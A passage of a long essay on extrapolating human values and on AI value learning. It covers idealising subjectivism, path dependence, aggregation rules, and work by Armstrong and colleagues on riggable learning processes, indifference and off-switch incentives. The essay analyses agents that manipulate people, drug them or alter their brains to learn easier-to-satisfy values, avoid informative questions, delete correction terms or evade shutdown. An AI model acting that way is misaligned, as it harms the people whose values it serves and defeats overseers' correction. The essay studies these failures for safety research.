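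Even so, a rough measure can help. Armstrong thinks people can rank distances without defining the starting point exactly. A universe of paperclips is very far away, a machine that only maximises money is quite far, and a world where recognisable humans do recognisably human things is much closer. On that scale, Armstrong 7's lifeless world is extremely distant, while a world without slavery is very close. The penalty would therefore rule out the lifeless world without letting the slave-owner block abolition.

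The same coarseness prevents the penalty from settling smaller disputes. It cannot determine whether a culture that has stopped honouring its ancestors has lost something or outgrown it, and gradual losses can add up for values like that one too. The penalty is more convincing as an outer limit than as a guide to where within that limit a person's values should end up.

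## Many idealised versions of one person, and who picks among them

Even within a limit on how far an extrapolation may go, one person's values could settle in many different places. Philosophers were arguing about how to choose among them in the 1990s, before CEV existed, because of a view that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some procedure that improved her as a judge, such as learning all the relevant facts. A moral realist could agree that a fully informed person would value the right things, but would say that she had discovered their value, whereas an idealising subjectivist thinks that her attitudes make them valuable. The subjectivist therefore has nothing outside the procedure to check the result against.

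Carlsmith regards the view as something like his best guess, but he worries that it is circular, indeterminate and passive. It looks circular because choosing the right procedure seems to take the same good judgement that the procedure was meant to provide. It looks indeterminate because equally reasonable procedures may give different answers. It looks passive because people who hold it may keep consulting a better self and never decide anything. These worries are more pressing for an extrapolating agent than for a philosopher, because the agent has to act on some answer.

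### What better information can settle

In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but he doesn't know that Doggo is a simple robot without feelings. Like Fred with the diamond, he lacks a single fact. Denny has his facts right. He knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity could save several lives, but he leans towards buying a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would donate. It is harder to say why that version of Denny should overrule the actual one, since a vivid enough picture of the piano might also change his mind.

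In *Why idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) asks why subjectivists want to improve a person's judgement before relying on it. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so a watch with a flat battery can be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Improving a person's judgement likewise makes sense if there are independent truths about value for her to track, but subjectivists deny that there are. They could rely on her actual desires instead, but those are often poor guides to what is good for her.

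David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not really a desire for that thing. He compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has her cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry for each, and varies the order in case toothpaste spoils the first taste. These steps give her an accurate idea of what each flavour is like without assuming that she ought to like a particular one. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

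Sobel's answer seems good enough to justify telling Alfred about his puppy, but it helps less with people whose values still conflict once they have all the facts. Carlsmith points out that subjectivists usually think no one can work out what to want for its own sake from facts alone, even if they know every fact.

### An adviser who has lived every life

The ice cream test also relies on the taster staying the same person throughout. In "Ideal Advisor" accounts, as Connie Rosati (1995) calls them, a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. Kurt Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains one of her doubts by noting that a person who chooses peach over licorice ice cream keeps the tastes she had before. But if she is deciding whether to spend her life attending closely to other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them, she is also deciding which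 sensibilities to develop. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser would have any authority. A person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it. Gerald Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), answers part of Rosati's case by counting a person's ideals about who to become among her present motives. This connects the adviser more firmly to the real person, but her ideals can conflict as much as her desires do. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

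Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raises a related difficulty. A person who has already kissed many people cannot experience a first kiss with someone new as she would have if she had never kissed anyone. Mark Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as writing that the limits full-information theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". One way around this is to have the adviser live each possible life, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. But the self who suddenly remembers everything may not judge those lives as the selves who lived them did. She might also go mad, or find ordinary human life so poor by comparison that she thinks the original person would be better off dead.

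A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 applies these objections to extrapolating a single person, and takes up Sobel's point that a person's informed self at one time may disagree with her informed self at another. The post suggests a parliament in which versions of her who started at different times and developed along different paths vote and trade with each other, so no member has to have lived every life. But someone still has to choose the members. If most of her possible lives would drive her mad, random selection would produce a parliament made up mostly of mad versions of her.

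The post defends this by arguing that CEV does not have to define what is valuable, only estimate it well enough to lead to a good future. Yudkowsky makes a similar practical case in a comment on crazy88's post. An AI could take its model of how a person decides, replace her beliefs about the world with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. This would stop her from drinking bleach she mistook for water. He grants that getting coherent preferences out of a messy model of a human takes more than extra knowledge.

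A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's 1994 paper, suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend life A and others recommend life B, the two lives may have no ranking. That is a reasonable conclusion for a philosopher, but an AI that has to arrange one life or the other would still need a way to choose.

### Who approves the procedure

Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce between tiny machines and compute something the present Joe cannot understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious, and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Joe can't settle the matter by checking whether galaxy Joe has kept his values, because those values are mixed up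 with his habits, beliefs and moods. A robot built to make paperclips, by contrast, might have its goal written in a known place, where an engineer could compare it before and after an upgrade.

He could trust whichever procedure he favours now. But he may be torn between procedures too, and telling him to use the best one is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them. He could also be wrong about which procedure to trust, and if his present opinion is final, nothing can correct the mistake.

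A person who asks his idealised self to choose the procedure is reasoning in a circle, since he first has to know which self that is. He could instead require only that a procedure produce someone who approves of it, but this rules out very little. Someone brainwashed into valuing paperclips would approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith describes a subtler case, a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors that reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns about the novel has to decide whether full information includes reading it, and if he does read it, he will say that it helped him see more clearly.

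Adding more checks doesn't create a natural place to stop. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or someone to check the checkers.

### Three judgements and six orders

Another of Carlsmith's examples is small enough to work through completely. It is a version of the philosopher Peter Singer's argument about a drowning child. Giovanni accepts three judgements:

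- A: It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- B: It is permissible to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- C: There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Any two of these judgements are consistent, but all three together are not. If an extrapolating agent goes through them one at a time and keeps each judgement unless it conflicts with those already kept, it will always drop whichever comes last.

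| Order | Keeps | Drops | What Giovanni concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or B, A, C | A and B | C | The cases differ. He must save the nearby child but may buy the suit. |
| A, C, B or C, A, B | A and C | B | He must save the nearby child and give the money away. |
| B, C, A or C, B, A | B and C | A | He may buy the suit, and may let the nearby child drown to save one. |

This is path dependence, where the result of reflection depends on the order or manner in which considerations come up. All three results are coherent, so no remaining conflict would prompt further revision. A penalty for distance from the original judgements may not separate them either, because each result keeps two of the three, giving a Jaccard distance of 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. Ten unrelated conflicts of this kind would produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, coherent results.

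Real people do not simply favour whatever they considered first. Carlsmith stipulates that Giovanni would give up C if he had to choose, and very few people would give up A. If the agent dropped whichever judgement he held most weakly, he would reach the same answer in all six orders. But this works only if the order does not also affect how strongly he holds each judgement. He might hold B much less firmly just after meeting a family that had lost a child to malaria than just after hearing a lecture about wasteful charities.

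A parliament would not necessarily help. Suppose it has three members, one for each result, and they vote on the judgements separately. Each judgement wins by two votes to one, so the parliament keeps all three, which are the judgements Giovanni started with. If the members vote on whole packages instead, the three packages tie with one vote each.

### Choosing without lying

An early objection to CEV on LessWrong was that even someone's mood when they hear an argument could affect whether they come to trust it. So to find out what a person would think after hearing everything, an AI has to decide which facts to show them, in what order and under what conditions, even if it only simulates the process. Picking the order at random is also a decision, and no way of learning everything is obviously neutral.

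Whoever makes these decisions has power over the result. An agent that wants Giovanni to keep buying suits only has to make sure that B does not come last. It can do this without saying anything false, and without hiding anything, since he will consider all three judgements in the end. The agent does not need to be malicious either, because its designers may reward it in a way that makes some answers more useful to it than others.

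A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this power could matter. Suppose that 100 results are all admissible, and that the agent and the person each score every result on a standard normal scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the one it likes most. The best of 100 independent scores averages about 2.5. If the person's scores have a correlation of ρ with the agent's, and the two are jointly normal, her expected score for the agent's choice is

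ρ × 2.5.

At a correlation of −0.3, a fairly mild conflict of interest, her expected score is about −0.75, and she would do worse than average roughly 78% of the time. A random choice would give her an expected score of 0, and if she could choose for herself, she would average 2.5.

A wider search makes this worse, even though the agent's interests are no further from hers. With 10 results, her expected score is −0.46, and with 10,000 it is −1.16. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, the agent's choice is as good for her as a random one, though she still misses out on what she would have chosen. If they are positively correlated, the agent's search helps her.

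These numbers depend on strong assumptions, so the direction of the effect is much more reliable than its size. Results that start from the same person probably resemble each other, so 100 of them may offer much less choice than 100 independent draws. The calculation also assumes that the agent predicts its own scores accurately, and the correlation of −0.3 is invented. Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the person has a fixed scale of her own while her values are changing. It could be the scale of her original self, whom Armstrong wants to have priority, but extrapolation is meant to improve on that self's judgement.

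Choosing by lottery would remove the agent's advantage without anyone having to measure what the person wants. This would help only if the agent had no influence over which results went into the lottery.

### A rule for combining people

Extrapolating the values of a group also requires a rule for combining its members' values. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg points out that an individual exists before anyone extrapolates her, and can object if the result misrepresents her. Humanity has no single will, and so cannot object in the same way, until someone has chosen a rule for combining the values of billions of people, who also disagree about what that rule should be.

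This contrast is less sharp if the individual is also a parliament of different selves, but the stakes are higher for a group because the losers are other people. Cederborg first considers rules that always choose an option if it would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and would slightly prefer, all else equal, that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Under any such rule, the AI would do so. In ordinary politics, the risk of a civil war would deter the majority, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that risk.

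Another approach puts everyone's preferences on a common scale and adds them up. One method divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, so that everyone's scores are equally spread out. Cederborg imagines Bob, who gives the highest possible score to one option and the lowest to all the others. Suppose there are 100 options, Bob scores his favourite 1 and the rest 0, and everyone else scores half the options 1 and half 0. The standard deviation is about 0.1 for Bob and 0.5 for each of the others. After rescaling, Bob's favourite is about 10 points ahead of his other options. Each other person's good options are only 2 points ahead of their bad ones, so Bob can just about outvote five people.

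Bob's advantage grows with the square root of the number of options. With 10²¹ options, he could outvote more than 15 billion people, and an AI choosing among possible worlds would have far more options than that. Bob would therefore get whatever he wants, even if everyone else considers it the worst possible outcome.

The bargaining method that starts by giving everyone an equal chance of being dictator would protect the 49%, because the majority would have something to lose, but it also lets a hateful 1% demand the entire future. The AI could be limited to changes that make nobody worse off, which would remove that group's threat. Cederborg objects that with billions of people, every possible action makes someone worse off, and so does doing nothing. The AI would then have no permitted option.

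He concludes that the problem lies in building an AI to do what a group wants, whatever the rule. He thinks each person needs meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts, and that an AI that follows a group cannot provide this. His example is Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to stay that way. Everyone else wants, equally strongly, for the AI to change him, and nobody has any views about personal autonomy. The AI will change Dave if it follows the group, but will leave him alone if it gives him meaningful influence over which preferences about him it adopts.

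The example shows that the two aims can conflict, but it leaves out much of what would normally protect Dave. Many people care about autonomy, and their extrapolated wishes might include leaving harmless people alone. Cederborg's requirement also needs a way to decide which preferences are about whom. Parents who want to raise their children in a religion have a preference about their children as well as about themselves. Even so, he gives a good reason to ask what a rule would do to the people who lose under it, as well as whether it represents the group fairly.

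### Convergence, agreement and shortlists

The choice of procedure would matter much less if nearly all reasonable procedures led to similar results. Carlsmith thinks they might, and that some agreement is likely even if they don't. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to eat as many bricks as possible or turn the universe into helium, so he can be fairly confident that these would be mistakes. Such agreement rules out absurd outcomes, but it may not settle the choice between galaxy Joe's machines and the puppies. Carlsmith also imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information. Convergence would not be reassuring in that case.

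Some people might bet on convergence anyway, reasoning that if the idealised versions don't converge, all the outcomes are on an equal footing and they lose nothing by following one. One of Carlsmith's readers answered that this is true only for people who have not yet made up their minds. Someone with firm convictions could give up something she thinks worth fighting for in exchange for the fairly arbitrary output of a procedure she does not understand well.

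An AI could also apply CEV's rule to the different versions of one person, acting only where they agree. This would block the helium and the bricks, but in Giovanni's case the three results agree only that he must give something up. The AI would leave the suit alone, and the distant child would not get the money. Unanimity can also be very hard to reach. If each of 100 results had an independent 95% chance of supporting an action, all 100 would support it only 0.6% of the time. Lowering the threshold would help, but the designers would still have to decide which procedures count. If they include brainwashing, there will be almost no agreement, and if they include only procedures they like, there may be too much.

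Carlsmith would treat his idealised selves as advisers. One of his friends was distressed to think that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure leads to it. He also shows why consulting such selves cannot replace choosing. Suppose a woman believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then gets full information. She still has to decide what to do, and asking what she would do in her own situation doesn't help.

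Carlsmith finds it easiest to trust an adviser who is a ghost with unlimited time and the ability to go anywhere, but who is not much smarter than he is. He can roughly understand what such a ghost would tell him. As he imagines the ghost building a civilisation that becomes stranger and cleverer, he loses confidence in its values. Advice is easier to judge when the advisers stay this close to the person, but they would miss whatever only a much greater mind could notice.

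This is an appealing answer for someone thinking about her own life, and it gives her a real veto over galaxy Joe. With an extrapolating agent, though, she could choose only from what the agent showed her, because she could not examine 59,049 versions of herself. We can extend the earlier calculation to a shortlist. If she sees three randomly drawn results out of the 100 and picks the one she likes best, her expected score is about 0.85. If the agent instead shows her its three favourites, and the correlation is still −0.3, her expected score falls to about 0.15. In both cases she makes the final decision with accurate information about all three results.

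## An agent that can choose how the question about values gets answered

The agent that drew up the shortlist had preferences about the answer. Designers can create such preferences accidentally by rewarding an agent for satisfying whatever values it learns. Some values are easier to satisfy than others, so an agent that can affect what it learns has a reason to learn the easy ones.

In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2014, Hibbard (2015) applied this warning to his own proposal. In 2001 he had suggested that AI systems learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He came to think that such a system might alter people to make them express more happiness. One of his illustrations shows a robot that earns its reward by helping someone with her work, then performs brain surgery on her so that the reward no longer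 depends on its help. Asking people to rate their own lives wouldn't avoid the problem, because people are part of the environment the system acts on, and it could change them to "make them easier to please".

### Cake or death

An agent can also get the answers it wants without surgery. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) points out that an agent already has some values when it starts learning others, and may use them to decide how to learn, which he calls motivated value selection. It could ask certain people certain questions, wait until they are tired, or ask leading questions. People often react differently to diverting a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of it, so an agent that generalises from single cases could ask about whichever case supports the rule it prefers.

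He illustrates it with an example borrowed from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent considers it equally likely that its purpose is to bake cakes or to cause deaths, with each cake or death worth one point. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which purpose is right.

Suppose the agent does not know what they will answer and judges its later actions by its present, divided values. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, which it now scores at 0.5, or cause three deaths, which it scores at 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it can cause three deaths and score 1.5 for certain, so it avoids the question.

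The obvious fix is to have the agent judge its later actions by the values it will hold by then. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. But suppose it already knows that the programmers will say "cake". Asking would then lead it to make one cake, for a score of 1, while killing three people when still uncertain would score 1.5. So it kills three people without asking, although it knows the programmers would have said "cake". If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have been eager to ask, and would have given something up to make sure that someone answered.

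An agent that judges the future by its present values therefore resists learning, while one that judges it by its future values has a reason to choose what those values will be. Armstrong proposes a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics": none of the agent's actions may change, on average, the probability it gives to any set of values being correct. Good reasoners already treat facts this way. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her should be convinced today. Under this rule, an agent that knows it would hear "cake" has to value cake already. An agent that thinks both answers equally likely can still move from 50% to 0% or 100%, because those average 50%.

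### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) generalise these ideas in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A history *h* is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations, and a reward function *R* gives each history a score. A learning process takes a history and returns a probability for each candidate reward function, written P(*R* | *h*). This definition covers asking questions and studying behaviour, and it would also cover an extrapolation whose result depends on what the agent does during the process.

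Each way of acting, or policy, makes some histories more likely than others. We can therefore work out the average reward function that the agent expects to learn under a policy π:

Σ P(*h* | π) × P(*R* | *h*) × *R*,

where the sum runs over all histories and all candidate reward functions. If this average is the same for every policy, both at the start and after any partial history, the process is unriggable. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push its expected values in a direction of its choosing.

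A process is uninfluenceable if it meets a stricter condition. There must be some rule P(*R* | μ) that links each possible environment μ to the reward functions, such that

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*),

where the sum runs over the environments. The history now matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The agent can find out more or less about the answer but cannot change it.

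The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Whether the child can rig the answer by choosing which parent to ask depends on what each parent would say.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
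| Each parent's answer is independent of the other's | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

The child follows the same procedure in all three rows. So a designer can't certify that a way of consulting people is safe from rigging without knowing how well the agent can predict their answers, and a more capable agent will usually predict them better.

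Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The converse holds in a weaker sense. Armstrong and his co-authors can turn any unriggable process into an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards, if they may enlarge the set of possible environments. The resulting values can be strange. In the second row, a child whose parents would both say "banker" gets 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The child behaves as before because these values match the original ones on average across the cases it can't tell apart, but neither parent recommended them.

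### What an agent would pay for easier values

Suppose an agent can settle a person's values in three ways. Procedure A always yields the values R1, which the agent can satisfy well enough to score 10. Procedure B always yields R2, which allows a score of only 4. A neutral inquiry yields R1 with probability 0.3 and R2 with probability 0.7, so it is worth

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8.

The agent prefers A, and would give up as much as 4.2 points to impose it.

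Suppose imposing A does damage that lowers the score by 3 points under both R1 and R2. The agent still imposes A, because 10 − 3 = 7 is more than 5.8, and then does whatever serves R1. But it could have run the neutral inquiry, ignored the result and served R1 anyway. That would have scored 3 points more under both R1 and R2, so the agent's choice is worse under every candidate for the right values. The agent makes this choice because it would not have ignored the result. If the inquiry had yielded R2, it would have judged its actions only by R2.

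The person may lose much more than the 3 points. If the neutral inquiry would have found her real values, and serving R1 achieves nothing under R2, her expected score is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × (−3) = 0. The inquiry would have given her 5.8.

A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an informal account of the same result, gives a more disturbing case. An agent can ask a man whether to give him heroin, or give it to him without asking. If it asks, he will say no, and the agent will learn values under which asking scores 1 and giving scores −1. If it gives him the drug, it will see his ecstasy and learn values under which giving scores 5 and asking would have scored 7. Asking is two points better under either set of values, but the agent gives him the heroin because it expects to score 5 by doing so and only 1 by asking.

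Some riggable processes do not lead to such a choice. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be relabelled, preserving weighted averages, so that the best policy is certain to do worse than some other policy under every one of them. An unriggable process never has this defect under any such relabelling. If a designer tests a riggable process and sees no harm, that may therefore only be because of which values happened to be easy to satisfy.

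Which way the agent rigs the answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the designer multiplied all scores under R2 by 3, the agent could get 12 from R2 and would prefer procedure B, even though nothing about the person had changed. Giving both sets of values the same maximum would remove the motive in this example, but the motive would return as soon as a change in the world made one set easier to satisfy.

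The same paper includes a small simulation of the child's problem. On a grid of twelve squares, an agent can walk to money, which is worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor, and it can visit either parent first. Each step lowers its score by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learns to avoid them. It stays undecided and takes the money for a nominal score of 4.9, but by the doctor's values it scores −0.1, compared with 0.9 for walking straight to the stethoscope. When the mother would say "banker" and hers is the correct answer, the agent goes to ask her, although it could have gone directly to the money. These runs show that ordinary trial-and-error learning finds the behaviour that the mathematics predicts. They don't show how often larger systems would behave this way, since the designers gave the agent a problem in which rigging is rewarded.

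### A coin flip instead of an inquiry

An agent can also undermine a process it cannot rig. Suppose a person's real values are equally likely to be R1 or R2, and an honest inquiry always finds out which. The agent may replace the inquiry with a coin flip that yields R1 on heads and R2 on tails. Both methods give each set of values a probability of one half, so the agent expects to learn ½R1 + ½R2 either way, and to score 7. It cannot push the result towards R1.

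The coin still influences the result. If the person's real values are R2 and the coin would land heads, the inquiry yields R2 and the coin yields R1, so the answer depends on which method the agent uses. The two methods are worth the same to the agent, so it flips the coin if that takes even slightly less effort. But the coin matches the person's real values only half the time. If serving the wrong values achieves nothing, her expected score falls from 7 to 3.5.

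An agent may strongly prefer one method over another even when both look balanced. In an example from the 2020 paper, a coin flip decides whether an agent will play chess as White or Black, and the agent is rewarded if it wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, a White victory and a Black victory each have a one-half probability of being the goal, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

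Armstrong had already met this difficulty in 2015. He imagined an agent that could make three of one thing or only one of the other, cakes or deaths, without yet knowing which it could make three of. If a reliable source is about to reveal that the harder option, the one it can make only one of, is right, the agent expects to score 1 if it listens and 1.5 if it doesn't. It therefore avoids the source, even though cake and death remain equally likely to be right. Armstrong strengthened his rule so that the agent's actions may not change the expected probability of any values given any fact. This rules out the coin, because if the person's real values are R2, the inquiry gives R1 a probability of zero and the coin gives it a probability of one half. He admitted that he did not know how to build such an agent and that the rule might be too strong to be useful.

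### Compensating the agent for a change of values

Another approach leaves the learning process alone and removes the profit. When an agent switches from values *u* to values *v*, the designers can replace its score with

*v* − E(*v*) + E(*u*),

where E(*v*) is what it expects to achieve under the new values and E(*u*) is what it would have expected under the old ones if nothing had changed. Suppose the agent would score 6 by keeping its present values. If it learns R1, it gets 10 − 10 + 6, and if it learns R2, it gets 4 − 4 + 6. It expects 6 whatever happens, so it will not pay anything to impose procedure A. This is called indifference.

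*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies an indifference method to the example of a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Humans check 1% of guests and penalise the robot's mistakes. If the robot is rewarded for both jobs together, it gives everyone a wristband, because this earns 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 for judging ages honestly. If it is compensated when it switches from the first job to the second, it gains nothing from extra customers and gives wristbands only to guests who look mature.

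Indifference has a serious drawback for extrapolation, because an indifferent agent has no objection to manipulation. If procedure A takes ten minutes and an honest inquiry takes a year, the agent will choose A to save effort. Armstrong notes that designers could add a preference for learning, but this would upset the balance that makes the agent indifferent, so they would have to weigh the two effects against each other.

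Armstrong acknowledges that an indifferent agent would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. An indifferent agent serving a landowner who wants timber today would fell every tree in her forest for a slightly better price, even if it expected her to love the forest by next week. An agent that serves someone's present values while it works out her better ones could do a great deal of harm in the meantime.

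The compensation is also fragile. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction term, so it has no reason to preserve it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a related scheme in which an agent that reaches an off switch receives the reward it would then have expected from continuing. This may not stop the agent from avoiding the switch, so the paper suggests giving it the reward it would have received by avoiding shutdown altogether. A designer who compensates an agent for a change of values has to solve the same problem, since the agent may gain by never reaching the point where the change occurs.

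### Values the agent cannot reach

The remaining remedies tie the agent's values to something it cannot alter. Armstrong, Leike and their co-authors illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only look inside. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. If it refers to what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again cannot change the answer. It can still write a note, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would have been there.

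They turn this into a method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, and the agent adopts the values it would have learned by following that policy, whatever it actually does. In the grid simulation, the default is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. When the four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, an ordinary agent asks the father because he is nearer, and it nominally scores 5.2. Judged by the mother's answers, it scores only 2.45, while an agent that takes its values from the default policy scores 5.0.

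But the mother is right only because the designers chose her. If they had chosen the father, the ordinary agent's shortcut would have been correct. The method protects the designers' choice of procedure from the agent, but it doesn't help them make that choice.

Hibbard proposes a simpler agent that scores each possible future by the values people hold now, so it gains nothing by changing them. It also counts only people who exist now, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easily satisfied. He accepts that this cannot be permanent, because the agent would still judge futures by people's old values after their values had developed. The agent must therefore update its picture of people's values regularly, whether or not its current values favour the update. But an agent that foresaw the updates and judged them by present values would have a reason to stop people from changing.

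In the comments on Armstrong (2016), *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the whole problem came from an unnatural design. Designers usually assume that a person's preferences exist before the agent acts and cause what she says and does, and that the agent infers the preferences from this evidence. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), for example, the reward depends on a parameter that only the human can see. Changing what she says would then only spoil the evidence. Christiano wrote that he could not construct any such agent that would manipulate people, even if its model of them was wrong.

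Another commenter, jessicata, supported him with a numerical example. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that someone likes heroin. Giving him heroin is worth 5 if he likes it and −5 if he doesn't, so the expected value is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5, or −1. The agent also believes that what he says about liking heroin will be right 80% of the time, whether it asks him before or after he takes the drug. It therefore expects a 44% chance of hearing that he likes it in either case, so it would learn nothing extra by drugging him, and it leaves him alone. Its prediction is wrong, because an addict will probably ask for more, but an agent that doesn't foresee this can't exploit it.

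Armstrong replied with an agent that does foresee it, and that also assumes people are perfectly rational. If a man will ask for heroin after someone has forced it on him, this agent concludes that he has always liked heroin in those circumstances. It would likewise infer that a person who says at gunpoint that she is happy enjoys the threat. The agent does not see this as rigging, because it believes it has discovered a fact.

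Christiano seems right that fixed values remove the motive to rig the answer. Finding those values then depends entirely on the model that connects values to behaviour, and observation alone may not show which model is correct. A person may eat apples because she likes them or out of irrational habit. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that watching an agent whose rationality is unknown cannot resolve this ambiguity.

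There may also be no fact about a person's values for a better model to find. Giovanni reached three different results from his three judgements about drowning children and suits, depending on the order in which he considered them. There may well be a fixed fact about what he would conclude from one particular order, and designers could tie the agent to it. They could also pick the order at random before switching the agent on. Either choice would make the process uninfluenceable, because the formal condition requires only that the answer lie outside the agent's control, so even an answer based on yesterday's weather would meet it.

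Designers could instead leave the question open and have the agent keep a 50% probability on each set of values. The formal definition allows this, since P(*R* | μ) need not be 0 or 1. But an agent that maximises the average would compare 0.5 × 10 for serving R1 with 0.5 × 4 for serving R2, and would again serve only R1, the easier values, this time without any manipulation.

### Learning how people want to deliberate

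In the same comments, Christiano described a more modest aim, which he attributed to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, though he warned that he might have misunderstood Russell. An agent could learn people's preferences about *how* to think through moral questions and then deliberate in that way, without trying to infer a finished view of something like population ethics.

This reply works well for part of the problem. A woman who has no opinion about the repugnant conclusion may be quite sure she wants to hear both sides, talk to her sister and avoid deciding while exhausted. Preferences like these are much more likely to exist before the agent acts than an opinion about the conclusion itself. They also rule out many of the tricks on Armstrong's list, so an agent that had learned them would have a reason to avoid leading questions even when asking them would be easier.

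But the incentive can reappear one level up. If the agent scores 10 under R1 and 4 under R2, a style of deliberation that leads to R1 nine times out of ten gives it an expected score of 9.4, compared with 5.8 for the neutral inquiry. The agent therefore has an incentive to find that she prefers that style. Designers would have to settle her preferences about deliberation before the agent could affect them, and she may be as torn about these as Carlsmith was about his idealised selves.

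She may also want to change her mind about the method halfway through. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if humans can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the modifications. To make a process unriggable, its designers have to get a lot right in advance, including exact definitions of what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but still allow corrections. Some such compromise looks unavoidable for an extrapolating agent, since people who reflect on their values are likely to change their minds about how to reflect.

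Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, doubted that AI would help people deliberate as quickly as it helped them with other things. Computers have so far helped most with activities that people understand well mathematically, such as chess and scientific calculation, and he expected moral philosophy to be among the last to benefit. Christiano thought this problem should be treated separately from controlling AI, and tentatively expected philosophical mistakes to do only modest harm for some time. The two problems can be kept separate as long as nobody has to act on the outcome of the deliberation. An agent that must act on someone's values before she has finished deliberating needs provisional values, and if it can choose them, it again has a reason to prefer the ones that are easiest to satisfy.

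## An assistant that settles a divided person's conflicts

People ask for help with their work and holidays before they have finished deliberating, so an assistant has to handle their inner conflicts somehow. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, argue that most alignment proposals try to make a system do what a person wants without considering the conflicts within that person.

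In Kulveit and Hadshar's simple model, a person has several parts, each with its own goals, a shared world model, and an aggregation rule, written Σ, that turns the parts' wishes into actions. She is self-unaligned if her parts want different things, so that "what she wants" has no single answer. One can test an alignment proposal by asking whether she would count as aligned with herself under the proposal's own definition. For most proposals, the answer is no or unclear. The model also fits a group, with the voters as parts and the election as Σ.

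In this model, "what she wants" could mean whatever Σ produces, such as her request. It could also mean what the separate parts want, or what a better rule than Σ would produce from their wishes. A natural standard for a better rule is Pareto optimality, which means that no part could do better without another doing worse.

### The productivity assistant and the holiday planner

In Kulveit and Hadshar's first example, a user asks an assistant to make her more productive at work. The assistant notices that she also pays attention to friends, family, sport and art, and that she would probably pay more attention to work, at least for a while, if she stopped caring about them. So it makes her stop caring. It may understand that she doesn't really want this, but it acts on her request, which is the output of Σ. The parts of her that love her friends had little influence on the request, so they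 have little effect on what the assistant does.

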